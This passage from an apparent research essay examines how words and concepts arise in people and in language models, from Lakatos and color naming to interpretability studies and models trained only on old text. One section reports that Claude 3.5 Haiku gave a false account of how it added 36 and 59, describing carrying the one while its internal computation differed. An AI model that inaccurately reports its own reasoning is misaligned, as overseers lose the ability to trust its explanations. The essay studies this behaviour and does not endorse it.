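Builders were fairly accurate from the start, typically with about one block out of place, and they improved. The architects' instructions got shorter by about 10.8 words with each repetition. "Block" and "horizontal" became rarer, and "shape" and "C" became more common. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* illustrates the change with an instruction to place a red block on a blue one, which gives way to "build an arch". As with the tangrams, different pairs' vocabularies became less alike, even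 though nearly everyone came to name whole towers.

To explain why people named towers, McCarthy and colleagues built a model with two parts. The first part learns which pieces are worth storing. It starts with a small library of commands, such as "place a horizontal block" and "move right", and after each trial it considers adding a chunk, f, made of existing commands. Its preference for the enlarged library is proportional to

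exp(−w × size of library) × exp(−total length of the towers seen so far, written with that library).

The first factor penalizes large libraries and the second penalizes long descriptions, with w setting the balance. A new chunk is worth adding if it saves more than w commands overall. For example, a chunk that saves five commands each time it appears needs to appear only once when w is 3.2, but twice when w is 9.6. This is the same condition as the break-even inequality for coining a term, with w in place of the effort of learning it. If w were zero, the model would memorize whole scenes.

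In the second part, the architect decides what to say. Each possible instruction gets a score:

(1 − β) × ln(chance that the builder understands) − β × length.

Suppose spelling out a tower takes four steps that the builder is certain to understand, while "C" takes one step but might fail. With β at 0.3, the long version scores −1.2, and "C" beats it if its chance of success exceeds about 28%. With β at 0.1, that threshold rises to about 72%. The architect therefore starts by spelling out blocks and switches to naming towers as the builder's actions show that the new word is working. A β of 0.3 matched people best. With β at zero, the architect never stopped spelling out blocks, and with β above 0.5, it switched too early and caused mistakes.

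The model failed to match people's behavior in one way that bears on technical vocabulary. It always learned smaller chunks, such as the two blocks that form the lower left of both the "L" and the "C", before it learned any whole tower. People rarely named these chunks. McCarthy and colleagues couldn't tell whether people had failed to notice them or had noticed them and not bothered to mention them. Whether people name a part evidently depends on more than how many words the name saves. It may help that "C" was already a word and that a tower looks like one object.

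*PACE* (2024) criticizes the model for fixing in advance what messages mean, including messages nobody has introduced yet, and for capping the size of the library. The first criticism is partly fair. The model's architect starts out unsure which new label goes with which chunk, but the architect and builder always learn the same chunks at the same moment. In a real workshop, the apprentice usually doesn't yet see the part the expert is naming.

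### Naming the condition a proof needed

Mathematicians sometimes get a new term in the opposite way, by discovering that an argument doesn't work. The classic account is *Proofs and Refutations* by the philosopher Imre Lakatos, which first appeared as a series of articles in 1963 and 1964. It is a dialogue in which a class discusses Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces:

V − E + F = 2

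where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

The teacher offers a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy. The teacher imagines that the solid is hollow and made of rubber, cuts out one face and stretches the rest flat on a table, so that V − E + F should now be 1. Drawing diagonals until every face is a triangle doesn't change this total, because each diagonal adds one edge and one face. The teacher then takes the triangles away one at a time from the outside. Each removal takes away either an edge and a face, or two edges, a corner and a face, so the total still doesn't change. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and putting back the missing face makes 2.

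The students then find solids for which the formula fails. A cube with a cube-shaped hollow gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and a square picture frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Some students protest that these are not real polyhedra, a response Lakatos calls "monster-barring". Others restrict the formula to convex solids, which have no dents or holes. This avoids the counterexamples but also excludes many dented solids for which the formula holds.

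Lakatos prefers to look for the step of the proof that fails. The picture frame can't be stretched flat even with one face removed, so the class makes that step a condition and calls a solid "simple" if it can be. Another counterexample, a small cube standing on the middle of a larger one, shows that this condition isn't enough. Its surface does stretch flat, but it gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. The proof fails at the ring-shaped face around the small cube, because a diagonal drawn across a ring doesn't cut it in two. The theorem therefore needs a second condition, that no face has a hole in it.

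Lakatos calls concepts like these "proof-generated". Someone who sorted solids by appearance would have little reason to invent "simple" in this sense, since it groups a cube with a spiky star and leaves out a picture frame. The concept is valuable because of what it lets people prove. The compression models above would also have difficulty here, because they name patterns that have already recurred, and the class needed its word after a single failure.

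Lakatos's other main example is uniform convergence. In 1821 Cauchy published a proof that if infinitely many continuous functions (functions without jumps) add up to a definite value everywhere, their sum is also continuous. In 1826 Niels Henrik Abel pointed to a sum of smooth waves that does have jumps. He then confined himself to a safe class of sums, and nobody found the fault in the proof until Philipp Ludwig von Seidel did in 1847.

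A simpler case shows what Seidel found. The functions x, x², x³ and so on are all continuous for x from 0 to 1, but they approach a limit that is 0 everywhere except at x = 1, where it is 1. Getting within 0.1 of the limit takes the 4th power at x = 0.5, the 22nd at x = 0.9 and the 230th at x = 0.99. No single power is that close for every x below 1. Convergence is uniform when, for any permitted error, however small, a single stage works for every x. Cauchy's theorem is true with that condition added. Seidel called the fault "arbitrarily slow convergence", and mathematicians later settled on "uniform convergence" as the name for its absence.

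The history is more complicated than Lakatos's moral suggests. The failed proof gave uniform convergence its importance, but the idea also had other sources. Christoph Gudermann had remarked on convergence "in the same degree" in 1838 without making much of it, and his student Karl Weierstrass used the idea in the 1840s and later made it standard. George Stokes also reached a version of it in the same year as Seidel. Historians still disagree about whether Cauchy meant by "converges everywhere" what modern readers think he meant. If he didn't, his proof may have been less flawed than it looks.

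### Borrowing a word or making one up

Anyone who finds a new concept has to name it, and many scientists reuse an ordinary word. "Force" meant strength or compulsion long before physicists gave it an exact meaning, which took a long time to settle. In 1847 Hermann von Helmholtz published an essay on the conservation of "force", by which he meant what physicists now call energy.

When a technical term is borrowed from everyday language, its familiar meaning helps learners get started but sometimes misleads them. In 1982 the physicist and education researcher John Clement asked engineering students to draw the forces on a coin as it rises after a toss. Most drew an upward force, although once the coin has left the hand, only gravity and a little air resistance act on it. This mistake fits the everyday sense of "force" as something a moving object has. But people who have watched carts stop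 when nobody pushes them might make the same mistake whatever word they used.

Sometimes a word's old meaning hardly matters. Michael Faraday used "field" for the region around a magnet. Mathematicians writing in English use the same word for a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, while those writing in German call that system a *Körper*, which means "body". Neither word's everyday meaning helps much with the algebra, but students learn it in both languages.

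Faraday instead adopted new words in 1834 for the two terminals through which current enters and leaves a liquid. The usual word, "pole", suggested that they attracted matter as a magnet does, and he doubted that. He consulted William Whewell, a Cambridge scholar, who proposed "anode" and "cathode", from the Greek for "way up" and "way down". A reader who meets "anode" for the first time won't assume that it attracts matter, but can't guess its meaning either, and has to learn it entirely from a definition or examples.

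### Names as compression

Several researchers think that one principle explains much of this, namely that a good vocabulary gets the most use out of the fewest distinctions. The most careful test is in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018), which used records of how speakers of 110 languages from nonindustrial societies named 330 color chips, along with similar data for English.

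They gave each language two scores, both in bits. Complexity measures how much a speaker's choice of word depends on the exact shade in mind. Accuracy measures how much the word tells a listener about the color. In a simplified case with four equally common colors and no uncertainty about shades, a language with one word scores zero on both, and a language with four words scores two bits on both. Real shades blur into each other, so accuracy falls behind as words multiply. The best language for a given balance is the one that minimizes

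complexity − β × accuracy.

A listener can't get more information from a word than the speaker's choice of it contained, so accuracy never exceeds complexity. Therefore, if β is 1 or less, no language does better than one with a single word for all colors. As β increases, more words become worthwhile, and each value of β has its own ideal language.

Real languages came close to these ideals, with β averaging about 1.03. To test whether any sensible set of color words would do as well, Zaslavsky and colleagues made 39 altered versions of each language by shifting its boundaries around the color circle, as if "red" covered oranges and "yellow" covered greens. The real language did better than every altered version in 93% of cases. The theory also explains why speakers of the same language disagree about some chips, since new categories emerge gradually as β rises.

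The theory predicts that the simplest languages should separate out yellow first, but their main words are for black, white and red. The method is also somewhat circular, because the researchers estimated how often people need each color from the same kind of naming data. They guarded against this by testing on languages they had left out of the estimate. When they assumed instead that people need all colors equally often, the fit was worse but still good.

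Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, found a similar balance in neural networks that had to tell each other about colors. The balance depended on the networks using discrete signals rather than continuous ones. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extends the account to names for household objects and animals. No one has to aim for efficiency for this to happen. In simulations by Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, efficient color words emerged when networks both talked to each other and taught their successors, and less clearly when they did only one.

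Mathematics is a harder case, because its terms build on one another. A magma is a set with a rule for combining any two members. If the bracketing of longer combinations doesn't matter, the magma is a semigroup. A semigroup with a member that leaves the others unchanged when combined with them is a monoid, and a monoid in which every combination can be undone is a group. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) continues this chain through abelian groups, where order doesn't matter, to the integers.

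In *Compression Is All You Need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) propose that this kind of nesting distinguishes the mathematics people value from the many other statements that follow from the axioms. They use place notation as a model. Someone whose only number word is "one" must write it 999 times to express 999. Adding names for ten and a hundred reduces this to 27 words: nine hundreds, nine tens and nine ones. If every power of ten has a name, any number up to r needs at most about 9 × (log₁₀ r + 1) words, so a few new names let people express much larger numbers briefly.

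This works because the order of the ones doesn't matter. Names shorten strings much less when order matters and any letter can come next. A two-letter alphabet has 2ʳ strings of r letters, far too many for a modest list of names to cover. Aksenov and colleagues prove that if the number of names of each length grows only as a power of that length, nearly all long strings shrink by no more than a constant factor.

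To find out which case real mathematics resembles, they analyzed MathLib, a library of computer-checked mathematics with about 464,000 entries. They measured the length of each entry as written, and again after replacing references with their contents until none remained. Entries as written stayed at around 50 to 120 tokens, even with 300 layers of references beneath them, while the expanded length roughly doubled with each layer. One seven-token abbreviation expands to 10⁴⁸ symbols, and the longest entry expands to about 10¹⁰⁴, far more than Bourbaki's number 1. This pattern matches place notation rather than the free strings.

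Part of the result is unsurprising, because MathLib's contributors split up long entries as good practice, which would keep entries short whatever the subject. Another finding matters more for vocabulary than the headline result: Aksenov and colleagues got little compression when they counted only definition-like entries as names, leaving out lemmas and theorems. Most of the saving seems to come from citing results, not from having words for concepts. Still, mathematicians could hardly state the results without the words, and the count doesn't include that benefit.

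### What compression leaves out

Aksenov and colleagues accept that history and culture influence what mathematicians find interesting, and they show how their own measure of interest can go wrong. The measure gives high scores to short statements with long proofs. One example is the statement that a certain formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 in fewer than k symbols. Some gigantic values of k have very short descriptions, so the statement can be short even when every proof of it is immense. It gets a very high score, although few mathematicians would care about it.

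Compression also doesn't explain why people adopt one of two equally short words for the same thing. In 1964 Murray Gell-Mann and George Zweig independently proposed that protons consist of smaller particles, which Gell-Mann called quarks and Zweig called aces. Gell-Mann was already a leading physicist and published in a journal, while Zweig had just finished his doctorate and his version remained a laboratory report. Physicists adopted "quark", probably in part because of Gell-Mann's prestige, although the word is also odder and more memorable than "ace".

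A fashionable term can spread well beyond where it is useful. René Thom's "catastrophe theory" classified the ways a smoothly changing system can jump, and in the 1970s enthusiasts applied it to subjects as remote as prison riots. The theory drew sharp criticism and most of these applications faded, though the mathematics was sound. Its dramatic name may have helped it spread and contributed to the backlash.

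A term borrowed by analogy can suggest new questions as well as save words. Calling electricity a "current" invites people to ask what corresponds to pressure or to a narrow pipe, and some of those questions have good answers. A meaningless syllable of the same length would have compressed just as well but wouldn't have suggested those questions. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) is sympathetic to compression and suspects that some AI-written proofs are hard to follow because they lack helpful definitions. He also thinks that accidents of history have shaped the existing mathematical literature, and he asks whether a systematic search could find better definitions than the ones people happened to make.

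### Does someone without the word lack the concept?

If words only compress ideas, people who lack a word should still be able to have the thought, but with more effort. A stronger view holds that people can't have some concepts until they have the words for them. The best-known test uses numbers, because the Pirahã, a small group of hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers.

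Michael Frank, Daniel Everett and colleagues first checked that claim in *Number as a Cognitive Technology* (2008). They showed Pirahã speakers a growing row of spools of thread and asked how many there were, then did the same with a shrinking row. Speakers used the word earlier researchers had translated as "one" for a single spool when the row was growing, but for as many as six when it was shrinking. The word seems to mean something closer to "few".

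The researchers then asked 14 adults to lay out as many balloons as there were spools, up to ten. When the spools stayed in view in a line, people were nearly perfect. When the researchers hid the spools before people answered, or dropped nuts into a can one by one, the answers were close but often not exact, and the errors grew with the quantity. Frank and colleagues concluded that the Pirahã understand exact equality without having words for it, and that number words help people remember an exact quantity once it is out of sight.

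Caleb Everett and Keren Madora (2012) challenged that conclusion. In their tests, Pirahã speakers made mistakes with more than three objects even when everything was in view. They suggested that the people Frank and colleagues tested had succeeded because Madora had previously given lessons in that village, using number words she had made up in Pirahã. If they are right, a few invented words changed what people could do even in a task that needed no memory, which is about as close as the evidence comes to showing that words can create a concept. But the lessons also included practice at matching quantities, and no one has separated the effect of the words from that of the practice.

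In a 2012 study by Frank and colleagues, English-speaking adults tried similar tasks while repeating speech aloud, which kept them from counting under their breath. They too fell back on estimates. They still had the concept of seven, but for a few seconds they couldn't use the word to help them remember the quantity. This result favors the view that number words help people store quantities, at least for people who already know how to count.

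Labels can also speed up learning. Gary Lupyan, David Rakison and James McClelland (2007) had people sort pictures of imaginary aliens into those to approach and those to avoid, and told them after each answer whether they were right. Some people also saw a nonsense word for each type of alien after answering. They learned faster, even though the feedback had already revealed the type. Telling people where each type lived was equally redundant and didn't help. Names may help where an arbitrary extra fact doesn't because they draw attention to what members of a category share. Since people who saw no names also learned the categories, the study supports a modest version of "words create concepts", in which a word helps a concept form but isn't necessary for it.

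In *Gaps in the Lexicon Restrict Communication*, Rissman, Liu and Lupyan (2023) tested whether having a word for a category helps people communicate about it. They used 20 categories that have a common name in either English or Chinese but not both. Chinese *tiáowèipǐn*, for example, covers everything one adds to season food, including pepper, sugar and soy sauce. One group of people saw nine words with three marked and wrote a clue for those three. Another group used the clue to pick out the three words. This second group did better when their language had a word for the category, and the advantage came entirely from clues that used the word. Yet speakers whose language had the word did not rate the members of the category as any more similar to each other. This is the clearest evidence for the view that words help people share concepts they already have. The categories were familiar, though,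 so the result is weak evidence about an idea as foreign to most people as uniform convergence.

Some people who lose language in adulthood can still reason. Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal (2000) described a man with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, who could barely produce or understand sentences but could still work out the causes of events and tell what another person would wrongly believe. In 2005 Varley and colleagues reported on three men who could no longer reliably tell who did what to whom in a simple sentence, but could still do sums with brackets and sums in which order matters, such as 12 − 5 and 5 − 12. The sums were written in digits, so the men were still using symbols of a kind.

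All of these men had spent decades speaking before their injuries. Their abilities show that an adult can reason with a concept after losing most of the language for it, but not that the adult could have acquired the concept without that language. Some abilities also decline with language loss. Lupyan and Daniel Mirman (2013) found that people whose aphasia mainly affected naming had more trouble picking out things that share a single property, such as being red, though they could still group things that go together in many ways, such as farm animals.

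## Do language models form concepts that have no word?

Psychologists have to infer a person's concepts from what the person says and does, but researchers studying a language model can also record every internal vector, change one, and see how the output changes. They began by looking for words that the model treats as single units even though they aren't in its token list.

### Words missing from the token list

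The software that splits text into tokens builds its list by counting which strings are common, so many ordinary words aren't on it. Llama 2, an earlier Meta model with about 32,000 tokens, receives "northeastern" as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Neither "north" nor "east" is among the pieces, yet the model uses the word correctly, so somewhere in its layers it must combine the four pieces into something that stands for the whole word.

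In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained probes on vectors from two Llama models. Each probe is a simple formula that takes the vector at one position and predicts the token there or a token just before it. The probes' accuracy fell steeply within the first few layers at the last token of a multi-token word or name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", but not at other tokens. Feucht and colleagues think that the model overwrites the pieces with a representation of the whole. The drop in accuracy doesn't prove this, because the information might survive in a form that simple probes can't detect.

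They then listed each model's hidden vocabulary by searching text for runs of tokens that show this drop inside the run but not across its edges. From 500 Wikipedia articles, they recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 and 900 for Llama 3 8B. About 45% of the Llama 2 sequences were ordinary words or names, compared with 5% for Llama 3, whose token list is four times as long and already covers more whole words. The Llama 3 sequences included longer units such as "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding". The method is crude, since it found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the text, and one of the top-scoring items for Llama 2 was a row of 72 equals signs.

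*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence because it tests whether the model can use the combined vector. Llama 2 receives "unhappiness" as three pieces, "un", "h" and "appiness". The researchers copied the model's vector at the last piece, put it into a new prompt in place of a word's embedding, and told the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word 64% of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input. About 23% of words failed with vectors from every layer, so the hidden vocabulary seems to have gaps too. The researchers also added some of these vectors to the model's vocabulary, for both input and output, and the model predicted text as well as before without retraining.

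A model might do this by recognizing common strings of tokens rather than words. To check, Kaplan and colleagues mixed 10,000 real words with nonsense words made by shuffling the same tokens. A simple classifier could tell the two apart with 89% accuracy from the vector at the last token, where the word is complete, but with only 61% accuracy from the vector at the second-to-last token.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) later examined the mechanism by taking words that have their own token and feeding them to a model in two pieces, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". In one of the earliest layers, attention carries a weak signal from the first piece to the second, and the next stage of the layer combines that signal with the second piece. When the researchers copied the signal from "poor" into the run for "error", the model's later vectors came to resemble those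 for "poor". The same two stages appeared in twelve models from eight families, but they don't always succeed. If "advanced" is split into "advance" + "d", Llama 2 seems to treat the "d" as the start of a new word and predicts endings like "raft".

The token list therefore doesn't determine which concepts a model has. But people already have words or stock phrases for nearly every concept in these experiments, so the results show only that a model can recover human vocabulary from arbitrary fragments.

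### How a model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers using concepts that differ from the ones people learn at school. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model completes "36+59=". They trained a second network to imitate the model's layers using features, units that each respond to a recognizable kind of input. They then followed how these features influenced one another to produce the answer.

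Lindsey and colleagues found that the model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, whereas a pupil would add 6 and 9, write 5, carry the one and add the tens. One path estimated the total. Its features for "about 36" and "about 60" led to a feature for sums near 92. The other path computed only the last digit, but did so exactly. A feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. The paths met near the output. The estimate can be off by up to four without causing a mistake, because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, and the only one within four of 92 is 95.

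The 6-and-9 feature was also active in text without a plus sign. In one example, the model was predicting the publication year of an article in volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960, which amounts to adding 36 to 1959. A distinction that the model reuses this widely is a concept. English has no word for it, although the phrase "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" defines it completely.

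Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a related pattern in three other models. They could describe the vector for a number a, up to a fixed change of coordinates, by

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first entry grows steadily and each pair after it goes around a circle, so the numbers lie along a kind of helix in nine dimensions. On the circle with T = 10, each step of one is a tenth of a turn, or 36 degrees, and all numbers with the same last digit share a position. To add two numbers, the model can add their angles. The number 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324, which add up to 540. That is a full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of numbers ending in 5. Going past a full turn drops the ten automatically, so nothing needs carrying. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the models' own vectors with ones calculated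 from the formula, the models could still do much of their addition, so they seem to use this pattern.

The two studies disagree about the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues describe features that work like entries in an addition table, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark infer a rotation. The studies used different models and tools, and neither method accounts for everything the model computes. Lindsey and colleagues say their tracing gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Both studies agree that the models treat the last digit separately from the size of the total.

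When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had reached 95, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They suggest that the model learned to add because that helped it predict the answers to sums, and separately learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations people write.

English has the words to describe what the model did. "The total is about 92 and has to end in 5" would have been roughly right. The model gave a false account because nothing in its training had tied its descriptions to its own computation, and a larger vocabulary wouldn't fix that. Familiar words may even have made the error harder to notice, since readers expect to hear about carrying the one. This applies mainly to explanations given after the fact, and less to working that a model writes out before it answers and then relies on.

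### Whether models sort things as people do

Arithmetic is an unusual case because it has exact answers. For everyday categories, psychologists have collected human judgments since the 1970s. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), by Chen Shani and colleagues, compares language models with three datasets of these judgments. The datasets contain 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, with ratings of how typical each item is of its category. The models ranged from about 300 million to 72 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

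For each model, Shani and colleagues used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the embeddings of the item names into as many groups as people use. They measured how closely these groups matched the human ones with adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for random groupings and 1 for identical ones. All the models did better than chance, and BERT, a small Google model from 2018, did better than many far larger ones.

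Models and people agreed much less within categories. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. If models did the same, the embedding of "robin" should be closer than that of "penguin" to the embedding of "bird". Across the datasets, these distances were only weakly related to the human ratings.

Shani and colleagues also scored how economical each grouping is, with a formula similar to the one for color words:

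complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is again measured in bits, here as the average number needed to identify an item's group. Eight items score 1 bit when split into two groups of four, but only about 0.54 when split into a group of seven and a group of one. Distortion measures how spread out the vectors in each group are. The models' groupings scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress more aggressively, while people keep distinctions that are less efficient but help them reason and adapt to new situations.

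This conclusion goes further than the measurements allow. The k-means algorithm chooses groups that minimize the spread of the model's vectors within each group. Human categories have no vectors of their own, so their spread is measured with the model's vectors too. This favors the k-means groups, because people made their categories for other purposes. The weak match on typicality doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence of a real difference. But it comes from embeddings, which are the same in every sentence and precede all of the model's layers. A model could represent how typical a bird is in its later layers and still show a weak match here. Shani and colleagues call their measures a proxy that doesn't capture every aspect of human abstraction.

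### Are larger models converging?

Even if today's models sort things differently from people, the difference might shrink as models improve. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks represent things increasingly alike as they become more capable, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. They reason that pictures and text both record the same world, so good models of either should arrive at the same statistical description of it.

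To test this, Huh and colleagues took a collection of captioned photographs. For each one, they found the ten other photographs with the most similar vectors in an image model and the ten other captions with the most similar vectors in a language model. If three of the ten matched, the photograph scored 0.3. Better language models matched image models more closely, but the highest average score was only about 0.16. They weren't sure whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference between the models.

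Gröger and colleagues argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that such scores can rise without convergence. Some measures give higher values for vectors with more dimensions, even when the data are unrelated. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, so a high score by chance is more likely. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that each item was paired with an unrelated one, and counted only agreement beyond what the shuffled data produced.

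According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), this correction removed most of the upward trend in measures that compare the overall arrangement of items. Larger models still matched each other more closely on which items are neighbors, but not on the distances between those neighbors.

Even that result may change. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the global trend can disappear because of how the correction treats the best match over layers, so global convergence remains an open question. By contrast, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the apparent agreement comes from spurious correlations. It recommends studying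 what models use their representations for, which is closer to what the addition studies did.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a way to include people in the comparison. If models converge on a shared picture of reality as they grow, and brains have that picture too, larger models should resemble recordings of brain activity more closely. Even that resemblance would be weak evidence about particular concepts, because a model and a brain might both distinguish stories about food from stories about war without dividing up either subject in the same way.

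Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between people and models to widen. They accept that it may have seemed to narrow while machines were catching up with people. But a system that surpasses people can do things people don't yet know how to do, so they expect its concepts to move further from human ones. They also point out that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can completely change a model's response, for reasons no person can follow, and they doubt that scale will remove this oddity.

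Hewitt and colleagues are right that trends measured below human level are weak evidence of what happens above it. The convergence tests mostly use photographs and captions of things people already have words for. Models that agree about dogs and bicycles may still form unfamiliar concepts in advanced mathematics or biology. Models could also converge with each other but not with people. For example, every large model might have a feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9.

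But superhuman ability doesn't always require new concepts. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 mainly by examining enormous numbers of positions, and its programmers had supplied most of the criteria it used to evaluate them. People can also learn new concepts from machines, as grandmasters have from AlphaZero, a later chess program. To test the prediction, researchers would have to compare the representations of people and models on tasks where the models are clearly better, and track whether the difference grows.

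Some of the resemblance between models that looks like convergence on reality may instead come from training on the same text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) note in *Introducing talkie* that nearly all modern models learned from the web, either directly or from the output of other models that did. One way to test this explanation is to train a model on different text.

### Models that have read only old text

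Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. Researchers could use models like this to test whether one can reach a concept that its training text doesn't contain. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training a model on everything written up to 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

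Such a test is hard to run on an ordinary model because it was trained on history books. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a 20-billion-parameter model five episodes, three from the history of science and two invented, and asked which of two proposals in each reinterpreted the existing theory. The model was right 87% of the time when the episodes had their original names and 48% of the time when every name was disguised, where guessing would give 50%. The paper concludes that the model behaved as if it were recalling the answers. But recall can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell from 83% to 25% on the invented episodes, which the model could not have seen in training. Disguising the names must also have removed useful clues.

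Levine and colleagues tested talkie on Python, a modern programming language that no author before 1931 could have described. They showed models trained on old text a few short programs and gave them 100 attempts to write each new one. The models improved slowly with size, but solved only problems that needed a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the most impressive case, talkie saw a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and changed a plus sign to a minus to write the decoder. Levine and colleagues think this suggests a grasp of inverse functions. That is plausible, but mathematicians wrote about inverse functions long before 1931, so talkie applied an old concept in a new notation.

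The independent researcher Michael Hla tried something closer to Hassabis's test, with a model trained on text from before 1900. *Can AI Achieve an "Einstein-Style" Scientific Breakthrough?* (Zhang, 2026) describes the results, drawing on a feature in *Nature*. Hla gave the model observations that led to quantum theory and relativity, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea that light comes in packets. But it didn't develop the idea, and mostly it produced plausible-sounding physics of the period without connecting the observations. If a model gives many answers and the researcher already knows the right one, some answer will probably resemble it.

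These failures are weak evidence that vocabulary was the obstacle, because the models aren't good at much else either. We wouldn't expect a model that struggles with school science to discover relativity, whatever words it knew. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested several of the models on easy school science questions, most with four choices. A pre-1900 model that appears to be Hla's got 36.7% right and talkie got 55.8%, while a modern model less than a third of talkie's size got 77.4%. Some of the questions assume modern knowledge, and the old training texts are full of scanning errors. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such scans learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on the same texts transcribed by hand.

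A success would also be hard to interpret, because later knowledge gets into the training data through misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. Despite its filters, talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

Luo and colleagues took more care than most to keep modern language out of their model, TypewriterLM. They built its list of 32,000 tokens from the historical texts alone. When they trained it to follow instructions, they accepted an example answer only if all its words came from a source passage written before 1913, apart from a short list of words like "the" and "this". These steps restrict the tokens and the wording of the example answers as well as the training text. As intended, the model assigned lower probability to descriptions of events after 1913 than to descriptions of earlier ones, whereas a modern Llama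 model showed little difference. Luo and colleagues tested whether TypewriterLM's knowledge stopped at its cutoff, but not whether it could form ideas from after that date.

Removing human language altogether doesn't guarantee better concepts. Zhang also describes an experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues, who trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned from orbits rather than text, so human words couldn't have constrained it. But when the researchers looked for the law of gravity it was using, they found a different, incorrect law for each system, even though the same simple law applied to all of them.

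In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models have a deeper limitation. He distinguishes deduction, which applies a rule to a case, from induction, which finds a rule from many cases, and abduction, which proposes a new explanation. He argues that Einstein had too little data to find general relativity by induction and couldn't have deduced its axioms, because deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy concludes that Einstein must have made a leap by abduction, and he thinks language models can't do the same because they have no simulated or sensory experience of a physical world. The paper offers no experiment. Even if its account of Einstein is right, it doesn't show that a model trained on text can't propose a new premise, and Hla's model did propose something like one, even if only by luck.

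More direct experiments with training data have tested for new facts rather than new concepts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) varied how many facts appear exactly once in a training set. Statisticians use the share of such one-time facts to estimate how much remains unseen. If 200 of 1,000 documents each contain a fact found nowhere else, the next document has roughly a 20% chance of containing a new one. As that share rises, a well-calibrated model should make more statements that go beyond its training data, some true and some false. If half of its plausible guesses are right, it makes one discovery for each error. Models trained on sets with more one-time facts recovered more chemical formulas and DNA changes that scientists published only after the models' training data ended. Each discovery was a new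 combination of familiar symbols, as "houseboat" is of "house" and "boat", so the experiment shows that models can go beyond their training text, but not that they can form a concept missing from it.

The best evidence that language models can form concepts that have no word comes from mathematics. In May 2026 an AI system disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. Mullainathan, who is otherwise doubtful that current models find general laws, told *Nature* that this was a real conceptual advance. He thinks the system introduced some small new abstractions, built from ideas already in the mathematical literature, rather than just searching through possibilities. It wrote its proof in symbols and words that mathematicians could read, so the new abstractions didn't need a new vocabulary to be useful.

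## What does it cost to make a model reason in familiar words?

A proof in ordinary mathematical language shows that familiar words can express new ideas, but not what a model gives up by using them. To estimate this, some researchers make a model write readable prose and measure how much accuracy it loses, while others let a model reason without prose and measure what it gains.

### Keeping to one language

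In January 2025 DeepSeek described R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of its R1 model. R1-Zero learned to reason by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. DeepSeek rewarded it for right answers and a simple layout, but not for readable reasoning. During training, its score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning was difficult to follow and often switched between English and Chinese.

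For R1, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1*, they introduced a language-consistency reward:

reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

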